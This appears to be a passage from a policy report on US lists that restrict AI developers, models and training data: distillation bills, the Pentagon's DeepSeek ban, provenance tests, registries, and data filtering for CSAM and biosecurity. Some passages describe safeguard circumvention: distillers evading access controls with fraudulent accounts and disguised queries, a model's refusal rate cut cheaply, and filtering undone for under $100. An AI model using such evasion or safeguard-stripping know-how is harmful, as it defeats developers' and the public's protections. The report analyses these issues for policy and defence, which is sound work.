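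The six companies also differ in their listing status. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, Alibaba joined the 1260H list in June 2026, and the committee had approved an entry for DeepSeek but not published it. The agencies accuse Z.AI of having distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, about a year and a half after its listing. The listing may have made it harder for Z.AI to buy chips, but it evidently did not stop the company from using American models.

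### The two bills on model extraction

Two bills would create a list specifically for this conduct, the AI Model Extraction Attackers List. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), and the other is the U.S. Senate's BLADE Act (S. 5252). They define an attack in almost the same words, as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another" AI model. The model must belong to a US owner. The extraction must also involve at least one of the following:

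- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- breaking terms of use that specifically prohibit training or improving another model on the outputs.

The first two describe deception or evasion, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported would clearly qualify. The third is much broader because the developer writes the terms. If one developer forbids customers to train on its model's answers and another allows it, the same experiment would count as an attack only against the developer that forbids it. A developer can also change its terms or exempt a favoured customer, since both bills exclude anything the owner expressly authorizes. The companies that supply most of the evidence would therefore also write part of the legal test, often in cases against their own competitors.

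Neither definition has a minimum size, although the Senate bill's full title includes "Large-scale". Even a small university laboratory could therefore meet the third condition. Officials would probably ignore such a case, but the text does not require them to. Setting a minimum number of queries, or limiting the third condition to companies that also hid their identity, would exclude most of these cases without protecting any of the large campaigns.

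Both bills let officials infer an attacker's purpose from certain query patterns, and an independent testing firm could match nearly all of them. Such a firm sends many similar questions about one capability, perhaps from several accounts, and is often busiest just before a new model comes out. A careful distiller might match fewer of the patterns. Just Security describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide the pattern.

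Besides finding the purpose of the queries, officials have to connect the accounts to a company, and the bills contain no guidance on how to do this. A reseller's traffic may come from dozens of customers. On a public list of named attackers, a mistake about who sent the queries would do more damage than a mistake about why they were sent.

The bills differ most in what happens after officials identify an attacker.

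| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the public list | State Department | Commerce Department |
| How long it stays public | Up to five years | No stated limit |
| Entity List | The review committee must vote on whether to add the attacker | The Commerce Department must add the attacker |
| Asset freeze | The president may impose one | The president must impose one |
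| Presidential waiver | None, since the freeze is optional | Allowed after certifying to Congress that it serves the national interest |

The House text requires a committee to vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, but only those identified after the government's first assessment is complete. That assessment may take up to 180 days, and the vote is due within 210 days of enactment, so if officials used all the time allowed, the committee would vote on only one month of findings. Companies identified in the first assessment could still appear on the public list and face an asset freeze, but the bill would not require a vote on adding them to the Entity List.

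The DeepSeek case shows why the difference between "may" and "must" matters in practice. The committee voted on DeepSeek and the entry still did not appear, so the House requirement to hold a vote would not have changed the outcome. The Senate version would have required the listing or a written explanation to Congress. It would still leave officials some discretion, because they would first have to determine "which, if any" foreign parties had carried out attacks. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing could interpret the evidence cautiously at that stage.

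Mandatory penalties also make errors more harmful. Under the House text, a doubtful case could lead only to a name being published on a website. Under the Senate text, the same finding would lead to an export restriction and an asset freeze unless the president intervened. Because both bills define an attack loosely, the Senate's penalties would be easier to defend if they applied only to fraud and evasion.

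Neither bill is law. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, shows that the House committee amended H.R. 8283 before approving it in April, so the version that reaches the floor will differ from the one in the table. It still needs votes in both chambers. The Senate bill is at an earlier stage. Senator Hagerty introduced it on 5 August, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. That committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is a co-sponsor, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them or includes them in another law first.

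### Where US lists disagree

An extraction list would add to a set of US restricted-party lists that are already inconsistent. The Pentagon designated CXMT as a Chinese military company under the Biden administration, while the Commerce Department held off on adding it to the Entity List. An American toolmaker that checked only the Entity List would not have found CXMT.

Lowe's clearest example is the contrast between the Pentagon's 1260H list and the Commerce Department's Military End User List, which restricts exports of certain dual-use items. Both are supposed to identify Chinese military companies, and they share many state-owned firms, but only the 1260H list names consumer technology companies such as Tencent, Alibaba, BYD and Unitree. The Military End User List is explicitly incomplete, and exporters must make their own inquiries about companies that are not on it. Lowe asks whether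 exporters should now assume that every company added to the 1260H list is also a military end user, which the government has not told them.

Agencies have adopted each other's lists in bulk, but they have chosen different sets. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refuses equipment certificates from testing bodies owned or controlled by companies on any of several lists. The Pentagon's research rule uses ten lists, including the 1286 list of foreign universities and institutes, which is not in the FCC's set. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a third approach for federal grants, which would cover entities on lists that agencies maintain under certain laws. A university with grants from the Pentagon and a civilian agency might have to screen the same partner against two different sets of lists.

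Some disagreement between lists is reasonable. The 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States, while the Entity List has no such condition, so a Chinese laboratory with no American business could belong only on the Entity List. A single master list would hide these differences. Lowe instead proposes "mutual recognition", in which agencies would honour each other's lists where the risks are similar. The original agency would keep control of its entries, and other agencies could still license particular dealings. A company would not lose a university partnership because of a finding about, say, its role in a telecoms network. Mutual recognition would work only if each entry included a usable statement of the risk behind it, which many published entries lack.

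### The dispute over designation

Supporters of designation argue that private defences barely hurt the companies behind distillation. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours. Just Security recommends that the government act in stages: first Entity List entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then restrictions on their use of American cloud computing and sanctions on executives and account brokers, and finally full asset freezes if the distillation campaigns continue. At each stage the government would state what a company had to do to ease the pressure. Starting with the harshest sanctions would leave the government with nothing further to threaten and could provoke retaliation.

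The security argument is that copied capabilities may reach China's armed forces. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and other work suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safeguards. The contracts are good evidence of military use, but not good evidence that the useful part of those systems came from American models. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign improved the resulting model.

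The Chinese government rejects both the accusations and the lists. PC Gamer reported that its embassy in Washington called the White House's earlier claim of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander". According to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and using trade as a weapon. China's commerce ministry demanded that the Pentagon reverse the June additions, and Beijing responded later that month with its own listings. Alibaba has said it will pursue all legal avenues over the November listing and that its subsidiary Apex never diverted restricted chips.

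The withheld listings strengthen the complaint about politics. If officials can hold back an approved entry to protect a trade truce, a company's absence from the list doesn't mean they found it harmless, and other countries will suspect that some entries are bargaining chips too. American critics of the pause have a similar complaint. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

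Chinese commentators also argue that restrictions speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Hu Qimu, a professor quoted in Global Times, says that export controls have had limited effect on China's progress. That may be true of chips over a decade, but the argument is weaker against penalties for distillation, because distillation depends on continued access to American models.

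A different objection comes from within the United States. American developers trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have broken websites' terms, and Elon Musk accused Anthropic of "stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns used false accounts to evade explicit restrictions, and that American courts can deal with copyright claims against American companies. This distinction is fair where there was fraud, but it does not answer the objection to the third condition in the two bills, under which breaking a website's terms of use is enough by itself.

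## Lists of AI models

A government that wants to keep an AI model off its computers can name the developer, as a party list does, or try to identify the model itself. The US restrictions in force name developers. This works when the developer supplies the model directly, but other companies adapt, rename and redistribute open-weight models.

### The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. Contractors may not use it to perform Pentagon contracts, but the section does not restrict its use in their other work.

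The definition in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (archived by AGORA) covers any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The definition sets no minimum level of support, so a small grant from High Flyer to a university laboratory might bring the laboratory's models under the ban.

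The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and other military operations, and mission-critical functions. Pentagon researchers can therefore get permission to study DeepSeek's models for flaws. The same act requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

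For other developers, Section 1532 is much weaker. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that makes or provides AI and meets any of these conditions:

- it appears on the 1260H list or on the Consolidated Screening List, a Commerce Department compilation of several agencies' party lists;
- it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- it is under the unmitigated ownership, control or influence of one of those countries.

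The Secretary only had to consider issuing guidance that excludes these companies' AI, and only where he determines that the AI poses a risk to national security. If he issues the guidance, the ban on contractors takes effect automatically.

The law firm Freshfields merges the two definitions in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service also summarizes the section as a ban on AI from all four countries. A contractor who relied on either account would drop Alibaba's Qwen models from Pentagon work, though the statute requires this only if the Secretary has issued guidance on them. Contractors also have a reason to exclude models when in doubt. Freshfields expects that they will have to certify compliance, and a wrong certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false statements made to get government money.

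### What happens when one list borrows others

Because the definition refers to other agencies' lists, the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate each company separately, and the definition stays current as those agencies add and remove names. But the agencies made their lists for other purposes. For example, the Consolidated Screening List includes the Commerce Department's Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy American officials could not confirm, some of which may have done nothing wrong.

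Gaps in a list also carry over to anything that relies on it. The Commerce Department never published its approved Entity List entry for DeepSeek, so a ban that relied on the Entity List alone would have missed the company Congress most wanted to exclude.

Since the definition already covers every developer domiciled in China, the borrowed lists matter mainly for companies based elsewhere. An outdated or mistaken entry does the most harm to these companies, because they may not meet any other part of the definition. The Secretary's finding of risk is the main protection against such errors. An AI developer that copied the definition but skipped that step would be using a list of candidates as a denylist.

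Even an accurate list of restricted parties provides little evidence about the quality of a model. Alibaba is on the 1260H list because the Pentagon believes the company has ties to the Chinese state, but an engineer cannot infer from this whether a particular version of Qwen writes insecure code.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

A bill from June 2025 would come closer to listing models. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body for supply-chain risks in government purchasing, 60 days to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. An owner could ask for removal by certifying that no foreign adversary had developed its product.

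Agencies would have to "review and consider" the listed AI for exclusion and removal, again a weaker requirement than a ban. They could make exceptions for much the same purposes as the Pentagon can, but would have to notify the budget office and Congress in writing. Agencies would have 90 days from enactment to do their review, so a contractor might not see the published list until three months after that deadline.

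The bill is also loosely drafted. It defines a "foreign adversary" as a country and a "foreign adversary entity" as, among other things, a company based in that country or at least 20 percent owned by people or companies from it. The clause that creates the list uses only "foreign adversary". Read literally, that clause might cover AI built by the Chinese government but not by DeepSeek. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, and Congress could fix this by adding one word.

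The bill does not mention successor or derivative models. A model released the day after an update could also stay off the list for nearly six months, long enough for companies to build products on it.

Neither chamber has passed the bill. The House version was referred to the Oversight Committee on the day it was introduced, and a bill tracker entry, wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), shows no later action. Like the two bills on model extraction, both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them first.

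### What counts as the same model

The simplest way to identify a model is by a file hash, a short code (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method) that a program computes from the contents of a file. Two different files will practically never have the same hash, so a match proves that someone has an exact copy, and a list of hashes would produce almost no false positives. But anyone could evade the list in minutes, because saving the same model in another file format produces an entirely different hash. So does changing a single weight by an amount too small to visibly affect the model's answers.

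Fingerprints are meant to survive such changes. A developer can implant one by training the model to give an odd, secret response to a secret prompt. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues tested this on 11 models and found that the response survived later fine-tuning. The method works only if the developer cooperates, and DeepSeek has no reason to help the Pentagon find its models.

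A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words. It can expose copying, because a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected those traces with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. This could help the owner of a closed model prove distillation. Watermarking is much less useful for a list of open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can usually switch the watermark off.

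Statistical provenance tests need no preparation by the developer. Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) did this for all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A separate test in the paper, designed to resist disguise, could also match parts of a smaller model to the larger one that its developer had cut down to make it.

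Investigators can often see only a suspect model's outputs, because the model runs on a company's servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case. The test sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, and compares their next tokens. If the suspect's tokens match the possible parent's significantly more often than those of any unrelated model, the test reports that one derives from the other.

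Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 480. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion tries. This would be strong evidence that the suspect and the possible parent are connected, but not necessarily that one descends from the other, because models trained on much of the same text can also agree unusually often.

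The test had a precision of 90 to 95 percent and a recall of 80 to 90 percent on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total. This means that 5 to 10 of every 100 models it reported as derivatives were not derivatives, and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real ones.

This is good enough to decide which products deserve a closer look, but not to ban a product without further evidence. The models in the benchmarks had at most 4 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Their makers were also not trying to hide anything from the test, as a company with a listed model inside its product might.

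### One model through three companies

Suppose an American company downloads a DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it for customer service and sells it under a new name. A second company compresses that version to run on cheaper hardware. A third asks the compressed model a few hundred thousand questions and trains an American open-weight model on the answers. Each then offers its model to a Pentagon contractor.

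| Model | Section 1532 | File hash | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | Covered | Match | Match | Match |
| Fine-tuned version | Probably covered | No match | Match | Probable match |
| Compressed version | Probably covered | No match | Probable match | Probable match, with weaker evidence |
| Model trained on the answers | Probably not covered | No match | No match with DeepSeek | Uncertain |

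Something like the first step has already happened. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove Chinese government censorship. A contractor using such a model is still running DeepSeek's weights with some adjustments, so the natural reading of Section 1532 is that the ban applies. Perplexity could reply that it developed the finished product. The word "successor" does not settle this, because the statute covers a successor "developed by" DeepSeek, which fits DeepSeek's own next model better than another company's adaptation. Freshfields expects the word to raise complex questions in practice.

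The legal position is much the same after compression, but the contractor is less likely to know that the ban applies. The second company may not know where its supplier got the model. Compression also rounds or removes weights, which changes some of the model's answers. If investigators had to establish each link separately, with 80 to 90 percent recall and independent errors, they would find both links only 64 to 81 percent of the time. Comparing the compressed version directly with DeepSeek's original would be better, but investigators would first have to suspect DeepSeek.

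The legal text probably stops applying at the third step. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer developed it. A comparison of weights would correctly trace it to its American base. A comparison of answers might show a match with DeepSeek because the new model learned to imitate DeepSeek's, but an official would still have to explain why imitation makes it DeepSeek's AI. The No Adversarial AI Act would have the same problem, and probably one at an earlier step, since it does not mention successors.

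Whether a list *should* cover the third model depends on the danger. If the worry is that user data will reach China, even the first version is fairly safe when it runs on American servers. If the worry is hidden behaviour, training on another model's answers can pass some of it on. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, such as strings of numbers. The paper did not find this effect when teacher and student came from different base models, as they do here. The third model could still learn any bad habit visible in the answers, such as writing insecure code.

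A comparison of weights can also miss a model that the law covers. In 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. Section 1532 plainly covers them because DeepSeek developed them, but comparing their weights would identify them as American. A usable list would have to state whether it restricts a developer's products, a family of weights, or anything trained on a listed model's answers.

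### Chinese models inside American products

A November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China showed how common such adaptations have become. Their investigation began in April with letters to the home-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They later added the delivery company DoorDash.

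Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. A customer who checked the name "Composer 2" against a list of Chinese models would have found no match.

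Sales figures also reveal little about the use of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Downloads give a rougher measure. According to the report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository for open models. Many downloads are experiments, so the figure probably reflects developers' interest more than what runs in finished products.

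The chairmen's 12 recommendations call on the federal government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The federal ban would have a narrow waiver. Section 1532 only asks the Pentagon to consider such exclusions, while this proposal would make them compulsory across the government. The chairmen also propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. If suppliers filled in the list honestly, it would identify the first two versions in the DeepSeek example more reliably than any statistical test.

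The chairmen compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers, and DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

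The security evidence is also mixed. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company runs the models on American servers. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, which is a good reason to test a model before using it. They also report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open-weight model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. This is alarming, but barring the model from federal contracts would not stop criminals from downloading it.

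A derivative can be far more dangerous than the model on the list, but Perplexity's version of R1 may have troubled American officials less than the original did. An entry that treats a whole family alike will therefore be too harsh on some models and too lenient on others.

### Replies from users and open-model advocates

None of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment from The Record, a cybersecurity news site (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their fullest reply is therefore what they told the committees. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the parts it read that any of the companies had broken the law.

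In July, thirty-two companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by early August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). They argued that open models lower costs, reduce dependence on a single supplier, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to companies that run such models.

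Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories conceded that modified versions of a model are difficult to trace or reverse once its weights are public. They preferred targeted legal and commercial measures to sweeping restrictions. But targeted measures depend even more on tracing, because officials have to distinguish derivatives of a restricted model from derivatives of other models.

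Twelve days after the House report, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A ban on government use may reduce private use even without a wider law. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected software firms and cloud providers to consider the government's restrictions when choosing models. A software company with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to drop a model altogether than maintain two versions of its product.

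### Giving models stable identifiers

A registry could help restriction lists rely less on model names. It would give each model a permanent number and record its developer, the hash of each released file and the number of any parent model. A company that fine-tuned a registered model would add a new entry pointing to the original. A restriction list could then cite the original's number and state whether the restriction also covers fine-tuned versions, compressed versions or models trained on its answers.

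The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of medical device identifiers, which records names, models and versions so that officials can track a device throughout its life. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes this database and proposes similar national registries for the most capable AI models. Developers would register models before deployment, confirm or update their entries twice a year, and face fines set as a percentage of turnover if they failed to comply. To save work, they could group models into families and maintain details of only the most capable models, but a restriction list may need details of the smaller versions they left out.

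The earlier *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) goes further and proposes making it unlawful to deploy or use a large model that its developer has not registered. The registry would work as an allowlist for models above the size threshold. Customers would ask for proof of registration, so Anysphere's customers, for example, would not have had to recognize Moonshot's model themselves. But a company that hides its model's origin is also likely to leave the parent field blank, so officials would still need provenance tests to check entries.

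Computing would cost little. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes, and a computer that processes a gigabyte a second could hash it in about 11 minutes. Most of the expense would be people's time. If the paperwork took 40 hours a year per model at $150 an hour, 100 of the most capable models would cost their developers $600,000 a year in total, not counting the government's costs. But the repository Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. Spending an hour on each would cost $300 million, much of it spent on students' experiments and near-identical copies.

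A high threshold keeps the registry cheap to run but leaves out most small derivatives, including many compressed and distilled models. A sensible compromise would be to require entries only for models of any size that companies sell to the government or use in critical infrastructure. Far fewer models would need an entry, and an agency could demand the information under those suppliers' existing contracts.

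Confidentiality would be harder to settle, because both proposals would keep much of the registry confidential to protect trade secrets, while a buyer checking a product needs at least its number, hashes and parent. A company such as Anysphere, which sold a model under its own name without disclosing the Chinese model it was built on, may want to keep the parent secret.

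## Lists of datasets and data sources

When a company hides which model it built on, investigators can still compare some weights. They have much less evidence about training data, because developers rarely publish what they used and nobody can reliably recover it from a finished model. Most restrictions on data therefore apply before training, when developers can still exclude it. China's rules cover whole sources, such as a website. Child-protection organisations list individual images, and a group of biosecurity researchers wants to grade biological data by what a model could learn from it.

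### China's 5 percent rule

In October 2023, China proposed a blacklist of training sources in a draft standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). TC260 is a standards committee that includes officials from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police, according to Reuters' *China proposes blacklist of sources used to train generative AI models*. Under the draft, companies offering generative AI to the public had to assess each source of training data. If more than 5 percent of a source's content was "illegal and unhealthy information", the company had to blacklist the source and could not train on any of its content.

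Each company would have kept its own blacklist, with no duty to share it. The state would have set only one exclusion centrally, a separate ban on training with material blocked under China's cybersecurity laws.

The version now in force is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its rules on sources no longer mention a blacklist but keep the 5 percent threshold. A company must sample a source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if either sample exceeds the threshold. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset.

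The company must then filter everything it has collected. For each medium, such as text or video, people check at least 4,000 random items, and 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent. The risks include pornography, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and harm to the "national image", so a foreign developer that adopted a Chinese company's exclusions would also import political censorship.

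Neither version sets a sample size for judging a single source. Suppose two companies each check 100 random pages of the same website and exclude it if more than five are illegal or unhealthy. If the true share is 4 percent, each company has about a one-in-five chance of wrongly excluding the site. If it is 6 percent, each has a 44 percent chance of wrongly accepting it. Checking 4,000 pages with the same 5 percent limit would cut both risks to below 1 percent. Two companies following the same rule could therefore produce different lists, and a combined list would include sampling errors from both.

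It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates these documents, doubts that Chinese developers will follow them in the rush to release new models.

### Hash lists and the LAION-5B case

A percentage rule does not work for material that is unacceptable in any amount. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained partly on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned images. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported that the dataset included child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

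Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared images with databases of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, so he also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash describes an image's visual pattern, so it stays similar when the image is resized or recompressed. Thiel then searched for images resembling the matches and ran classifiers, which can find material that nobody has listed yet.

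The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. The researchers searched about 32 million entries and called the validated count "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

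LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) names the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre among its partners. LAION removed 2,236 links as a result, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. That is about one entry in 2.5 million, so the original dataset would easily have passed a 5 percent test for this material.

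The Stanford Internet Observatory advised developers to check future datasets against the same lists. In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and others pledged to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, under principles drawn up by the child-safety group Thorn. Google also says in the documentation for its open-weight Gemma models that it filtered for CSAM at several stages of data preparation. Outsiders cannot inspect the training sets to confirm the companies' accounts.

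Hash lists of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) come closest to a working shared restriction list for training data. Specialist organisations verify the entries, the material is illegal almost everywhere, and a developer needs only the hashes. Other hazardous data lack most of these advantages.

### Grading biological data

Some developers of biological models already leave out data on viruses, but they have no common standard for what to exclude. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University told Axios that without expert guidance, developers "make their best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data in connection with a 2025 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

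Pannu and colleagues then proposed sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might add to a model's dangerous capabilities (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*).

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
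| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

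At the upper levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would run their code where the data is held instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use patient records this way, although not for training large models.

Under a proposal that has not been adopted, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them. An institutional or regional committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

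Bloomfield and colleagues apply the scheme only to newly created data, so the existing public databases would stay open. This is a big concession, but it is hard to see an alternative when copies of those databases are already all over the world.

### What exclusion does to a model

Leaving data out of training affected the performance of two well-known biological models. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, and many viral proteins were left out of the training data for the protein model ESM3-open. Both models did poorly on tests involving the excluded material.

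Such comparisons give little evidence of how long the effect lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, therefore trained matching models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They tested how well the models predicted missing parts of proteins, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a protein touch.

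Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Scaling up improved the filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36 percent as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 percent. For other proteins, the figure was 99 percent. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single virus family, and some families showed almost none.

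Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the excluded proteins, and performance recovered almost completely. Even for the largest model, this cost at most about $80 in computing. All the tests measured prediction, so they do not show whether any of the models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

General language models follow a similar pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a model trained without text on dual-use biology kept its general abilities and resisted further training on such text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training fail much sooner. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

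That proviso is the best argument for restricting data at the source. If computing is this cheap, data is the scarce input, and a developer's decision to leave some of it out of training offers little protection while anyone else can download it and add it back.

Newer methods may make filtering more expensive to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while also pushing it away from the unwanted subject, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training as one that had only been filtered. Undoing filtering alone can cost less than $100, so a twentyfold increase would deter hobbyists more than governments or well-funded groups.

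### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried exclusion on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights in November. The company had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept general coding.

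Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

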